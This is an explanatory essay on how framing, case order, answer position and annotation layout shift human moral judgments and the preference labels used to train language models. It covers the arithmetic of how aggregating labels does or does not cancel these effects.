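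Random wavering doesn't fully explain the reversals, though. When the team trained a network on one session and tested it on later ones, errors for the least stable group increased with the number of choices since training. The increase was significant for networks trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, and just short of significant for the second (p = 0.06). Wavering around fixed priorities would have produced a high but constant error rate, so these people's priorities must have drifted during the study, which lasted two weeks at most. The cause could be fatigue or a considered change of view, and it can't be determined from the choices alone.

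### How much of the instability comes from presentation?

In both kidney studies, the researchers randomised the order of the features and the patients' sides each time they showed a repeated pair. The instability rates therefore mix presentation effects with fatigue, passing moods and real changes of view. Someone who always picks the left-hand patient when undecided would seem to waver on hard pairs, but would have looked stable if each pair had always appeared in the same arrangement.

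Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, by contrast, gave each participant the six dilemmas in a random order in the first wave and repeated that order afterwards. If someone judged the gas leak more harshly because it followed the footbridge, they would have seen the cases in the same sequence a week later, and their repeated verdict would have counted as stable. The 14% reversal rate therefore leaves out most of the effect of case order, and a new order in the second wave would probably have produced more reversals.

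A developer who repeats a preference comparison with the same wording and the same answer on the left will learn how much the rater wavers, but a rater who is consistently swayed by the wording or position will still look reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues have also found inconsistent answers in datasets used to train language models.

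## When is a changed verdict an error, and when is it a response to a reason?

A rater who changes a verdict when the wording or order changes may have made a mistake, or may have noticed something that matters. We can't tell which by measuring the shift, because that depends on whether the two presentations differ in a morally relevant way. In 2008 the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that framing effects give us reason to distrust moral intuitions in general. Critics have since challenged almost every step of his argument.

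### From framing effects to unreliability

Sinnott-Armstrong argued against *moral intuitionism*, the view that we can be justified in some moral beliefs simply because we understand them, without inferring them from anything else. McDonald and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, explain that this view depends on the claim that the processes behind moral judgments are reliable, meaning that a high proportion of the judgments they produce are correct. The argument runs as follows when applied to the "save" and "kill" wordings of the trolley problem.

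1. The two wordings describe the same action with the same outcome, so they are morally equivalent.
2. A person who judges it right to turn the trolley under one wording would judge it wrong under the other.
3. These verdicts can't both be correct, so at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which.
4. A process that often produces such conflicts is unreliable.
5. We ought to know this, so we shouldn't trust these verdicts without independent confirmation.

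Judging an act right when it is described with "save" and wrong when it is described with "kill" is inconsistent only because, as Demaree-Cotton puts it, someone who makes a moral claim is committed to the same claim about every case with no morally relevant difference. For example, a person who thinks it wrong to turn the trolley must think so even if someone tells the story in a Scottish accent.

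For a choice between two programmes, the argument also requires one programme to be better. If they are equally good, a person can pick the certain one under "saved" and the gamble under "die" without being wrong either time, because the wording only breaks a tie. A developer who fits scores to those choices would still record a preference that the person doesn't have.

### Are the two wordings equivalent?

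The psychologist David Mandel argued that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the certain programme saves 200 or more people under the first wording and 200 or fewer under the second, so it would be sensible to choose it under the first and gamble under the second.

Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% chose the certain programme under "saved" and 26% under "die". With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, so the gap halved. But each group had only about 38 people, and the reduction was not statistically significant. In *Exactly* (2013), Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the experiment with about 98 people in each group and found a strong framing effect even with the added word. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn also used "exactly" in a yearly class exercise,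 and in the two most recent years 63% of students chose the certain programme under "saved" and 25% under "die".

In another of Mandel's experiments, people who took the number as a minimum showed the usual framing effect, while people who took it as exact did not. This is better evidence for the "at least" reading, but Mandel didn't assign the readings, so some people may have chosen the one that fitted the choice they had just made.

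Schwitzgebel and Cushman offer two replies to Mandel. One concerns people who had just answered a similar question with the opposite wording. If "die" means "at least 400 will die" in the first question, it should mean the same in the second, so the wording should have the same effect in both. In an earlier draft of their paper, *Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, they report that 60% chose the gamble under "die" in the second question and 56% under "saved", a gap of 4 points compared with more than 40 in the first question.

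This reply is weaker than it looks, because the two percentages could be close together, roughly where Schwitzgebel and Cushman found them, even if everyone read the numbers as Mandel proposes. This would happen if a little under half of the participants repeated their first choice in the second question and the rest answered as if they had not seen the first.

Their other reply is more persuasive. Philosophers who know the literature on framing presumably know that the numbers are meant to be exact, so they should show a smaller effect, but they didn't. Among the 47 who claimed both expertise and a stable opinion on the subject, 86% chose the gamble under "die" and 42% under "saved". The sample is tiny, but a gap of that size is hard to explain as a misunderstanding about numbers.

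Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie raise a more general objection in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006). Two descriptions are *logically equivalent* if each must be true whenever the other is. Sher and McKenzie call them *information equivalent* only if a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. Speakers don't choose their words at random, so logically equivalent descriptions often aren't information equivalent.

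Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, prove the point with Bayes' rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials who think well of a programme describe it in terms of lives saved 80% of the time, and officials who think badly of it do so 40% of the time. A listener who starts out undecided and hears "saved" should put the probability that the official thinks well of the programme at

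0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67

A listener who hears "die" should put it at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 0.25. Both listeners hear the same facts about the programme, but the second has a reason to be warier of it.

In an experiment, the researcher assigns the wording at random, so it carries no information, but the participants don't know that. They could therefore be changing their verdicts because of a sensible inference from a misleading cue. Sher and McKenzie think the evidence for this is strong when a description gives a single proportion, such as "80% survival" or "20% mortality". They consider the evidence less clear for choices between a sure outcome and a gamble, such as the disease question.

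In *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, Żuradzki (2022) defends the usual pattern of answers to the disease question on moral grounds, appealing to fairness and to the difference between doing harm and allowing it. For instance, a person might favour the gamble because it gives all 600 people the same chance. But the gamble does that under both wordings, so fairness is as good a reason to gamble when the question mentions rescues as when it mentions deaths, though people may be less likely to think of it when the question mentions rescues.

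In *Analyzing debunking arguments in moral psychology*, Demaree-Cotton rejects her earlier assumption that a belief is suspect if it would have been different under another frame. She imagines an experimenter who makes her angry and then asks her to judge a story. Because she is angry, she takes the story seriously, notices that the victim has suffered an injustice, and concludes that the act was wrong. Had she been cheerful, she would have daydreamed and seen nothing wrong. Her anger is irrelevant to whether the act was wrong, but she reasoned well and her belief is justified. Critics of moral intuition therefore have to show how a frame changes the verdict, as well as how often.

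If she is right, a rater can be blameless and still supply a misleading label. For example, "saved" might lead raters to think about certainty, and "die" about equal chances. Each rater may weigh a genuine reason carefully, but labels collected under one wording will mostly leave out the reason that the other wording brings to mind.

### How many verdicts would have to be wrong?

Demaree-Cotton originally replied to Sinnott-Armstrong that framing effects make moral judgment untrustworthy only if frames change verdicts often, since nobody requires eyesight to be perfect before trusting it.

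To estimate how often the frame determines a verdict, she collected 30 statistically significant framing effects on moral judgments, most of them order effects, and left out the disease question. As in the car sale case, she treated each gap between groups as the chance that the frame had determined a verdict. The gaps averaged 20 percentage points, and the largest was 40. She concluded that about 80% of verdicts would have been the same under the other frame. The 20% average is well below the 45% probability of error that Sinnott-Armstrong had given as a clear example of too much.

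The philosopher Joshua May defended moral judgment in a similar way. McDonald, Yin and colleagues disputed his estimates in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (2019) and argued that framing effects would be a problem even if those estimates were right. In their 2021 paper, McDonald and colleagues objected to Demaree-Cotton's figure on statistical grounds, arguing that a gap between groups can't be read this way.

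The objection is correct. The gap gives only the minimum share of people whose verdicts the frame could have determined, so 80% is the most optimistic reading of the data.

There is also a correction in Demaree-Cotton's favour. A person whose verdict depends on the frame is wrong under only one of the two frames. If a share *c* of people would change their verdict, and each frame is equally common, the share of all verdicts that are wrong for this reason is *c*/2. With *c* at 20%, that is 10%. For Tversky and Kahneman's disease question, where *c* lies between 50% and 94%, it is between 25% and 47%, which reaches Sinnott-Armstrong's 45% only at the extreme. (People who give the same verdict under both frames may of course be wrong both times, so the total could be higher.)

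Several frames can also act at once. If three independent influences each had a 20% chance of determining a verdict, the chance that none did would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Demaree-Cotton acknowledges this worry but points out that nobody had tested how frames combine.

Whether any of these rates is too high depends partly on the stakes. McDonald and colleagues argue that an error rate we could tolerate in a harmless matter may be unacceptable when a moral mistake could break up a family. It also depends on the beliefs in question. Demaree-Cotton notes that most of the experiments used strange and difficult dilemmas, and that research outside ethics has found weaker framing effects, or none, where people hold strong attitudes. Framing experiments therefore give us fairly good reason to distrust quick verdicts on hard dilemmas, but little reason to doubt that torturing children is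 wrong. Framing is most likely to distort preference labels when the comparison is close.

### When an earlier case is evidence

Order is different because seeing one case can teach a person something about the next. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood, in a critique of the research on philosophers, distinguish *updating effects* from *genuine ordering effects*. An updating effect appears when people judge each case as they see it, and it may just reflect what they have learned so far. A genuine ordering effect is a difference between orders that remains when people answer after seeing all the cases.

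Most of the trolley experiments asked participants to judge each case as they reached it, and didn't ask again after they had seen the other cases. Suppose Push makes someone realise for the first time that saving five lives might not excuse killing one person. It is reasonable for them to judge Switch more harshly afterwards. Someone who judged Switch first did so without having had this thought.

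Horne and Livengood add that visual perception also shows order effects, so if we distrusted everything affected by order, we would have to distrust our eyes. Sometimes the order is informative, since we learn something different from seeing a smile turn into a frown than from seeing the reverse.

Schwitzgebel replied that this defence suits beginners better than professional philosophers, who are unlikely to learn anything new about the trolley problem from a short questionnaire. He also pointed out that the question about the doctrine of double effect came after all the cases, so the shift in 2012 was a genuine ordering effect even by Horne and Livengood's definition. But that shift did not reappear in 2015, so there is much less evidence of genuine ordering effects than of updating.

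Some philosophers see order effects as a sign of good reasoning. According to *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell cite three papers on order effects to show that people change their moral opinions to treat like cases alike. But treating like cases alike doesn't explain why judging Switch first has so little effect on Push.

An experimenter could separate learning from bias by showing everyone both cases and then asking for both verdicts again. People who saw Push first and people who saw Switch first would then have the same information, so if they were only learning, their average verdicts should converge. Any remaining gap would be hard to explain as a response to evidence, since the order of two invented stories is no evidence about the ethics of either.

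### Verdicts that form when someone asks

Some psychologists doubt the assumption made so far, that people have a moral view which a frame may distort. On the *constructed-preference* view, people often have no settled verdict on an unfamiliar question until someone asks, and they then build one from whatever the question brings to mind. Kahneman came to think that people have no underlying preference about the disease problem for the frame to hide or distort, and that our moral intuitions are about descriptions.

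Knobe reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He reports having three intuitions at once: that the certain programme is right under the "saved" wording, that the gamble is right under the "die" wording, and that the right answer can't differ between the two. He compares them to a visual illusion that persists after we know it is one. On this account, people do have settled intuitions about the case, but those intuitions conflict.

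Either way, it is misleading to describe the answers as noise around a true preference. Suppose that *u* is the true difference between the scores of the certain programme and the gamble. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 72% who chose the certain programme under "saved" imply a difference of 0.94, and the 22% who chose it under "die" imply −1.27. Random error around a single value of *u* would almost never produce two figures so far apart with about 150 people in each group. We therefore have to add a shift for each wording:

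*u* + *s* = 0.94
*u* + *d* = −1.27

There are three unknowns and only two equations. If "saved" shows people's true preference and "die" distorts it, then *s* is zero and *u* is 0.94. If "die" shows the true preference, *u* is −1.27. If the wordings distort it equally in opposite directions, *u* is −0.16. All three assumptions fit the data perfectly, and so does the view that people have no true preference *u*.

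The average across the two wordings depends on how often each is used, so it can't be taken as the true preference. With equal numbers of each wording, 47% choose the certain programme. If four prompts in five use "saved", 62% do, which turns a minority into a majority. Weighting the wordings equally may be fair, but that is a decision about fairness and doesn't show what people thought before they read either wording.

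The constructed-preference view doesn't fit every moral judgment. The kidney study participants who gave the same answer to easy pairs 99% of the time evidently had settled views on those pairs, and some of their inconsistency on the hard pairs may well have been noise. But noise doesn't explain answers that shift in a predictable direction with the presentation.

### A test for labels

If a rater had no verdict before seeing the prompt, the label can't misreport one, but it can still conflict with the rater's own standards. A workable test is to show the rater both presentations and ask whether the difference between them is a reason to choose differently. If the rater says no, but the choice changes with the presentation anyway, the change is an error. The essay *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* similarly counts judgments as unreliable when they depend on factors that seem morally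 irrelevant on reflection.

There is some evidence that people's judgments about reasons are more stable than their verdicts. Andow (2018), in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, asked people whether particular facts counted for or against an action, for example whether the death of an innocent bystander counted against pushing him. Changing the order of the cases, or replacing "Abigail" with "you", made little or no difference to their answers. In one experiment, though, only 72% agreed that the death counted against pushing. Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, suspected that the rest thought the question was whether pushing was wrong overall. When he reran two of the experiments with clearer instructions, about 90% agreed, roughly the same share as correctly worked out which of three people was the smallest.

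These reasons were obvious, and neither researcher asked whether a change of wording counts as a reason, so the support is indirect. A developer using the test should ask raters about the difference before reminding them of their earlier choices, since people may invent a reason to defend an answer they have already given. The test also won't catch a prejudice that the rater endorses, because it checks labels against the rater's own standards.

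A choice that changes when the two answers swap sides is easy to classify as an error, since hardly any rater would say that an answer is better because it is on the left. An undecided rater may reasonably pick the left-hand answer to move on, but the label then records a preference the rater doesn't have.

Most raters would probably agree with Knobe that the right programme can't depend on whether the user wrote "saved" or "die", at least if the prompt makes clear that the numbers are exact. In that case, a rater who chooses a different programme when the wording changes has made an error, although the developer can't learn from the test which of the two labels to discard. The wording may still be a reason to prefer one answer's tone. A user who writes about deaths may be frightened, and a rater could fairly favour the gentler of two answers that recommend the same programme. To apply the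 test, the developer would need to know whether the rater was judging the recommendation or the tone.

When a rater has seen a relevant comparison case first, whether a changed verdict is an error depends on what the rater learned from that case. Suppose a rater compares two answers about funding cancer treatment, and one points out that a treatment with a high survival rate causes months of severe pain. In the next prompt, about a different treatment, the rater marks down an answer that ignores pain. If asked, the rater would say that pain matters and that they should have been looking for it all along. The later label is better informed, and any earlier labels that overlooked pain should be revisited. But the change is an error if the rater can't name anything they learned and would have reached a different final verdict had the same two prompts come in the other order.

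## By what routes do these effects enter the labels used to train language models?

In the disease question, a rater compares Answer A, which recommends the certain programme, with Answer B, which recommends the gamble. The rater's choice could depend on how the user worded the prompt, how the model worded the answers, what the developer asked the rater, where each answer appeared on the screen, and what the rater had judged earlier in the session. Researchers have measured some of these effects in real labelling work, but mostly in tasks other than choosing between two answers to a moral question.

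### The wording of the user's prompt

The laboratory evidence is strongest for this route, with shifts of about 30 percentage points for the disease question and perhaps ten for other moral questions. Nobody appears to have published a test of this effect on preference labels, though one would be simple to run. A developer would write a prompt in two ways, pair both versions with the same two answers, show each version to a different group of raters, and compare how often each group chose Answer A.

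The closest evidence comes from Ghafouri and colleagues, who looked for reworded prompts in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They used software that measures similarity of meaning to find seven pairs of similar prompts, and judged that three were the same request in different words. When one person rated both prompts in such a pair, the two ratings were more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of cases.

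| Subject of the pair | Average rating under each wording | People who rated both | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 100 | 5.0% |
| Finding security weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 90 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 91 | 24.2% |

Only the reactor pair shows a clear systematic shift, of 15 points. For the app, more than a fifth of people changed their rating by over 30 points, but the average rose by only one point because increases and decreases nearly cancelled out.

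The pairs are also loosely matched. One Goldman Sachs prompt is about which degrees senior executives commonly hold, while the other is about where the chief executive went to college. One reactor prompt is about how to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms", which sounds like sabotage. The other is about how to "maximize reactor power output" while suppressing automatic shutdown, which could come from a reckless operator who wants more electricity. Someone may have a reason to rate these two differently. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so we can't tell how many of the large gaps would have appeared without any rewording.

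Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, who rated two reworded pairs. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points, but the shift was statistically significant for only one pair. Two participants (about 13%) moved by 15 points or more on either pair. Even if both had moved across the whole scale, they would have shifted the average by only about 13 points, so others must have made smaller shifts in the same direction. The survey is too small to show how common such shifts are.

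### The wording of the answers

A language model can describe the certain programme as saving 200 people or as leaving 400 to die. This choice could affect a label more than the wording of the prompt does, because both answers share the prompt and part of its effect cancels out, while a favourable description in Answer A raises only that answer's score. But if the two answers describe the same programme in opposite ways, the rater may notice that the descriptions are equivalent.

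The "kill" and "save" experiments suggest that raters would favour an answer that describes its recommendation in terms of lives saved. Testing this would require changing only the description while keeping the recommendation and the arguments fixed. No such test on preference labels seems to have been published. Researchers have instead measured which features chosen answers tend to have.

In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people compared answers from four language models. They wrote their own prompts, some about their values, controversial subjects or emotional wellbeing. Each additional 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.57. If two answers were otherwise equal, people would choose the one with 100 extra characters about 61% of the time.

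Sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and unwarranted praise, was also associated with higher ratings. An AI model scored each conversation for sycophancy from 1 to 10. After accounting for length and other traits, each extra point was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher on participants' 100-point scale. Each extra point of specificity, meaning concrete and tailored content, was associated with a rating 4.88 points higher.

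These are correlations, and longer answers may win because they contain more useful material. Not every study finds that longer answers win, either. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words. A developer can expect style to influence some labels, but has no direct measurement of how labels change when an answer replaces "saved" with "die".

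### The question put to the rater

In O'Hara and colleagues' experiment, changing "wrong" to "blameworthy" made little difference to most moral ratings. The experiments on punishment suggest a larger effect when raters choose between cases than when they score them. For preference labels, a developer might ask which answer is "better" or which is "less harmful". These questions differ in meaning, so a rater could fairly choose Answer A for one and Answer B for the other. It is a mistake to pool the two sets of labels as if they measured the same thing. No published experiment seems to have asked raters both questions about the same pairs of moral answers.

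The best experiment on the labelling screen itself is *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), in which 917 people labelled 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Everyone saw the same definitions, but each person was randomly assigned to one of five screen layouts. Nearly every tweet received three labels under each layout.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
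|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| For each tweet, hate speech and then offensive language | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| For each tweet, offensive language and then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The layout alone changed the share of hate speech labels by up to 6.7 percentage points. The single screen produced the lowest share of both labels, perhaps because people could tick one box and move on, while on separate screens they had to answer each question. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is also the most common layout, since it takes the fewest clicks.

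The size of these effects is hard to predict. In an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second. In the matching comparison by Kern and colleagues, the gap was only 1.4 percentage points.

Kern and colleagues also trained language models on the labels from each layout and tested them on labels from all five. For offensive language, the models trained on single-screen labels were the least accurate. Their accuracy, averaged between offensive and inoffensive tweets, was 77.2%, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others.

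In a study closer to preference labelling, Bansal and colleagues had some workers score single answers from 1 to 7 and others compare the same answers in pairs, either choosing one or calling them equal. The scores and the choices disagreed for 59% of 500 pairs, which the paper calls a feedback inconsistency problem. But the two methods favoured opposite answers in only 14.2% of pairs. In another 45% of pairs, one method produced a tie and the other did not.

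Different people did the two tasks, so much of the mismatch could be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also compared one worker's choices with the majority of three others doing the same task, and counted half a point when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%. By the same rule, agreement between scores and choices was

40.6% + 45.0% ÷ 2 = 63.1%

So people who scored agreed with people who chose about as often as people who chose agreed with each other. This comparison slightly favors the scores, because they were averages over three people, which should be steadier than one worker's choices. The 59% figure is therefore weak evidence that changing the task changes the label.

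Kirk and colleagues provide better evidence because the same people scored and ranked four conversations in one sitting. The highest-scored conversation also ranked first in 68.8% of trials. Agreement between the two orderings averaged 0.57 on Kendall's tau, so if there were no ties, people reversed about 21% of pairs. Changes of mind over several days can't explain these reversals, but careless use of the rating slider might.

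Scores and preferences agreed more closely in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a dataset that Nvidia built for training reward models. Raters saw two answers, scored each for helpfulness, and then said which they preferred and how strongly. After the team dropped the most discordant labels and averaged the rest, the difference in scores correlated at 0.90 with the strength of preference. Raters may have kept their choices consistent with the scores they had just given. Even so, when the averaged scores were equal, raters favoured one answer in 45.5% of cases, so a choice can record a difference that a five-point scale misses.

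None of these datasets shows whether raters give more weight to outcomes when choosing, as they did in the punishment experiments.

### The position of the answers

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

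Researchers often test AI judges for position effects by showing them each pair of answers in both orders. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a 2023 paper on replacing human labels with AI ones, the largest of three versions of Google's PaLM 2 chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%. When the largest version showed this bias, it favoured the first answer 94% of the time. A later paper, *FiRE* (2026), reports that AI judges of English-to-Chinese translations changed more than 30% of their judgments when the two translations swapped places.

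There is much less evidence on human raters. Wang and colleagues found that raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, with no overall preference in the rest. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap is a score difference of 0.13 in favour of the second answer, about a third of what a 60% majority produces. Slight preferences accounted for most of the gap, as we would expect if position mattered mainly in close calls.

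Wang and colleagues suggest that raters may have preferred the second answer more often because they remembered it better, or because stronger models may have written more of the second answers. The second answer also received the higher helpfulness score more often, in 39.3% of tasks compared with 33.9% for the first. But raters could see both answers when they gave those scores, so position could have affected the scores too.

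The data from Bansal and colleagues help a little because their workers scored answers one at a time. By these scores, the first and second answers were about equally good, with the first ahead in 29.1% of pairs and the second in 30.0%. Workers who compared the answers side by side preferred the first in 32.0% of pairs and the second in 37.1%, the same 5.1-point gap that Wang and colleagues found. This fits a small position effect if the numbering matched the order on the screen, but with only 500 pairs, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

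Kirk and colleagues randomised the positions of the four models. They also had GPT-4o imitate each participant, and the simulated participants showed much larger position effects than the real ones. A developer therefore shouldn't use results from AI judges to estimate position effects in people.

Asking raters what influenced them probably won't reveal a position effect either. Wu had 50 people choose between AI answers shown side by side and explain their choices on the next page. Four times per person, that page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People didn't object to 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. In many of their explanations, they praised details found only in the rejected answer.

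This doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary, because both answers were unfamiliar and participants could no longer compare them when they wrote their explanations. But the choices matched the labels already in the dataset only 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, so many participants may have had only a slight preference to remember.

### What the rater judged earlier

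Judging Push before Switch makes Switch seem clearly worse, and a labelling session can contain dozens of moral cases in a row. But no published experiment appears to have varied the order of moral prompts and measured the effect on choices between two answers.

There is tentative evidence of order effects in other kinds of labelling. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes a project in which people scored how subjective texts were. One annotator noticed that they tended to give lower scores to texts that followed several highly subjective ones. This is one person's impression, but the paper also cites reports of order effects in other labelling tasks, including work by Beck and colleagues (2024) on hate speech and offensive language.

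The hate speech experiment gives a rough estimate of the effect of task order. People who labelled all their tweets for offensive language first found it in 59.0% of them, compared with 54.4% for those who had already checked up to 50 tweets for hate speech. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech also fell, from 33.5% to 31.8%, when that task came second. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may explain lower quality in the second batch. A tired rater who answers "no" to get through the work would produce this pattern, but so would a rater whose standards had changed after seeing many unpleasant tweets.

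If a rater applies harsher standards to both answers equally, the preference label doesn't change. But a tired rater may stop reading closely and choose the longer answer, or whichever is on the right, which changes the label. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit preference data for changes in a rater's state during labelling, but treats the resulting distortion of labels as a possibility to investigate.

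### Looking for contradictions in existing data

A developer who already has a large dataset can't repeat the data collection with different wordings and orders, but can look for people who contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with PluriHarms and PRISM, the dataset that Kirk and colleagues followed up. In PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote prompts and scored up to four models' answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100.

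Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs in PRISM in which one person had scored nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of them (20%), the scores were 15 or more points apart. But only 65 of the 136 had identical answers. In the other 71 the answers differed, so people may have had good reason to score them differently. In a robustness check in the same paper, the rate was 55% over about 44,000 pairs. Most of these were probably different models' answers to a single prompt, so the higher rate is even weaker evidence about whether people contradict themselves.

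The team then took the 44 pairs in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same, and sorted them into four kinds.

| Kind of response | What it means | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no real view but answers anyway | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 as a reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever comes to mind | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
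| Measurement artifact | The person misreads the answer or misunderstands the task | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The person cares about the question but hasn't made up their mind | 1 | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good scored 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend treating each kind differently. They would discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, fix the task where it confuses people, and train on genuine preferences.

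But the scores alone can't show which kind a pair belongs to. The team decided partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. They thought this implausible for greetings and thanks, and classified all 18 such pairs as non-attitudes. They present the strong link between content and classification as evidence that the categories are meaningful, but the link follows partly from how they sorted the pairs.

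The examples also have other explanations. People in PRISM scored answers next to other answers, and experiments on joint evaluation suggest that this affects the scores. Someone might score a plain greeting 100 when the other models reply clumsily and 50 when one replies more warmly. That person would still have a view about greetings, and the difference in scores would come from the comparison.

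### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters also judged prompts to be 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes verdicts more lenient instead of cancelling out.

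That conclusion depends on how they measured inconsistency. For each person, they took at least five different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, and calculated how much the ratings varied. They divided this by the variation expected among prompts drawn at random from everything that person had rated. A low ratio counted as consistent. The measure doesn't use repeated or reworded prompts, and a careful rater should give different ratings to prompts that differ in how harmful they are.

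In an invented example, two people each rate five prompts on a dangerous theme and five harmless ones. Both give every harmless prompt 0. The first person gives all five dangerous prompts 100, so the variation within the theme and the ratio are both zero. The second gives them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, which produces a ratio of about 0.7. Both might repeat exactly the same ratings a week later, but the second person scores as less consistent because they distinguished between the dangerous prompts. Their average rating across all ten prompts is also lower, at 30 compared with 50.

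A group of raters like these would show a link between "inconsistency" and leniency even if every rater were consistent. In PluriHarms, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. Some of this correlation may come from real instability, but the measure can't distinguish that from strict raters using the top of the scale for everything dangerous.

The 18.6% figure has further problems. Removing the inconsistent raters meant dropping the half whose inconsistency was above the median. The team then simulated panels of five and took the majority verdict, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. The verdict flipped for 17 prompts when the panels came from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 is about 11%. Adding the two counts gives 28 prompts, or about 18.7%, which is close to the published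 figure.

Small panels will also disagree about close cases no matter how the raters are chosen. To show that inconsistency caused the flips, Ghafouri and colleagues would need to compare their result with the number of flips produced by random halves of the raters. That comparison would not show how majority voting affects a systematic shift.

These contradictions are all between scores, whereas a preference label records a choice between two answers. If both answers' scores fall by 20 points, the choice stays the same, but a two-point change in one score could reverse a close choice. A developer therefore can't work out from the contradictions in PRISM and PluriHarms what share of preference labels would change. The repeated kidney choices are a better guide, though they are between patients rather than written answers.

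## Does combining many labels remove the effects, or does the trained model inherit them?

Collecting more labels removes a presentation effect only if different raters see different presentations of the same pair of answers. If they all see the same presentation, extra labels just make the developer more confident in a result that the presentation helped to produce. If certain presentations usually occur with certain subjects, a reward model can learn the effect of one as an effect of the other. Language models' moral answers change when the wording changes, but it is hard to show that the models learned this from labels.

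The arithmetic below uses the disease question again, with Answer A recommending the certain programme and Answer B the gamble. It is based on the assumption that raters would choose between the answers as Tversky and Kahneman's participants chose between the programmes, so 72% would pick Answer A under the "saved" wording and 22% under the "die" wording.

### When raters see different presentations

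Suppose that 80% of raters think Answer A is better, but that in 30% of comparisons the rater simply picks the answer on the left. If each answer appears on the left half of the time, half of these picks match what the rater would have chosen anyway. The other half, 15% of all labels, go the wrong way. Answer A keeps 85% of its own labels and gains 15% of those that Answer B would have had:

0.85 × 80% + 0.15 × 20% = 71%

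More generally, if a share *p* of raters would choose Answer A and random flips affect a share *e* of the labels, the recorded share for Answer A is

*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*

Subtracting one half from this gives (1 − 2*e*)(*p* − ½). The flips therefore multiply Answer A's lead over an even split by 1 − 2*e*, which here cuts it from 30 points to 21. They can reverse the lead only if they affect more than half of the labels.

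The size of the lead still matters, though, because the Bradley–Terry formula turns it into a score. When the share in favour drops from 80% to 71%, the score difference falls from 1.39 to 0.90. More labels won't restore it, since they only make the estimate of 71% more precise. In PRISM-X, each additional 100 characters was worth about 0.45 points. If that held here, Answer B would need about 200 extra characters to catch up, not 300. The developer also needs more raters to be confident of the winner. Putting the expected result two standard errors from a tie takes about 7 raters at 80% and about 19 at 71%.

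The wording moves raters in a consistent direction, towards Answer A with "saved" and towards Answer B with "die", unlike a random flip. If a coin toss decides which wording each rater sees, the expected share for Answer A is 47%, the average of 72% with "saved" and 22% with "die".

Whether such a mix picks the right winner depends on the sizes of the two shifts. Let *u* be the score difference without any shift, and suppose that one wording adds *s* to it while the other subtracts *s*. If *F* is the Bradley–Terry formula, the average share is

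½[*F*(*u* + *s*) + *F*(*u* − *s*)]

Since *F*(*x*) + *F*(−*x*) = 1, this is above one half when *F*(*u* + *s*) is greater than *F*(*s* − *u*), that is, exactly when *u* is positive. Equal and opposite shifts therefore don't change which option wins, but they bring the result closer to a tie. If the shifts in the disease question were equal and opposite, *u* would be −0.16, but the 47% share implies a difference of only −0.12.

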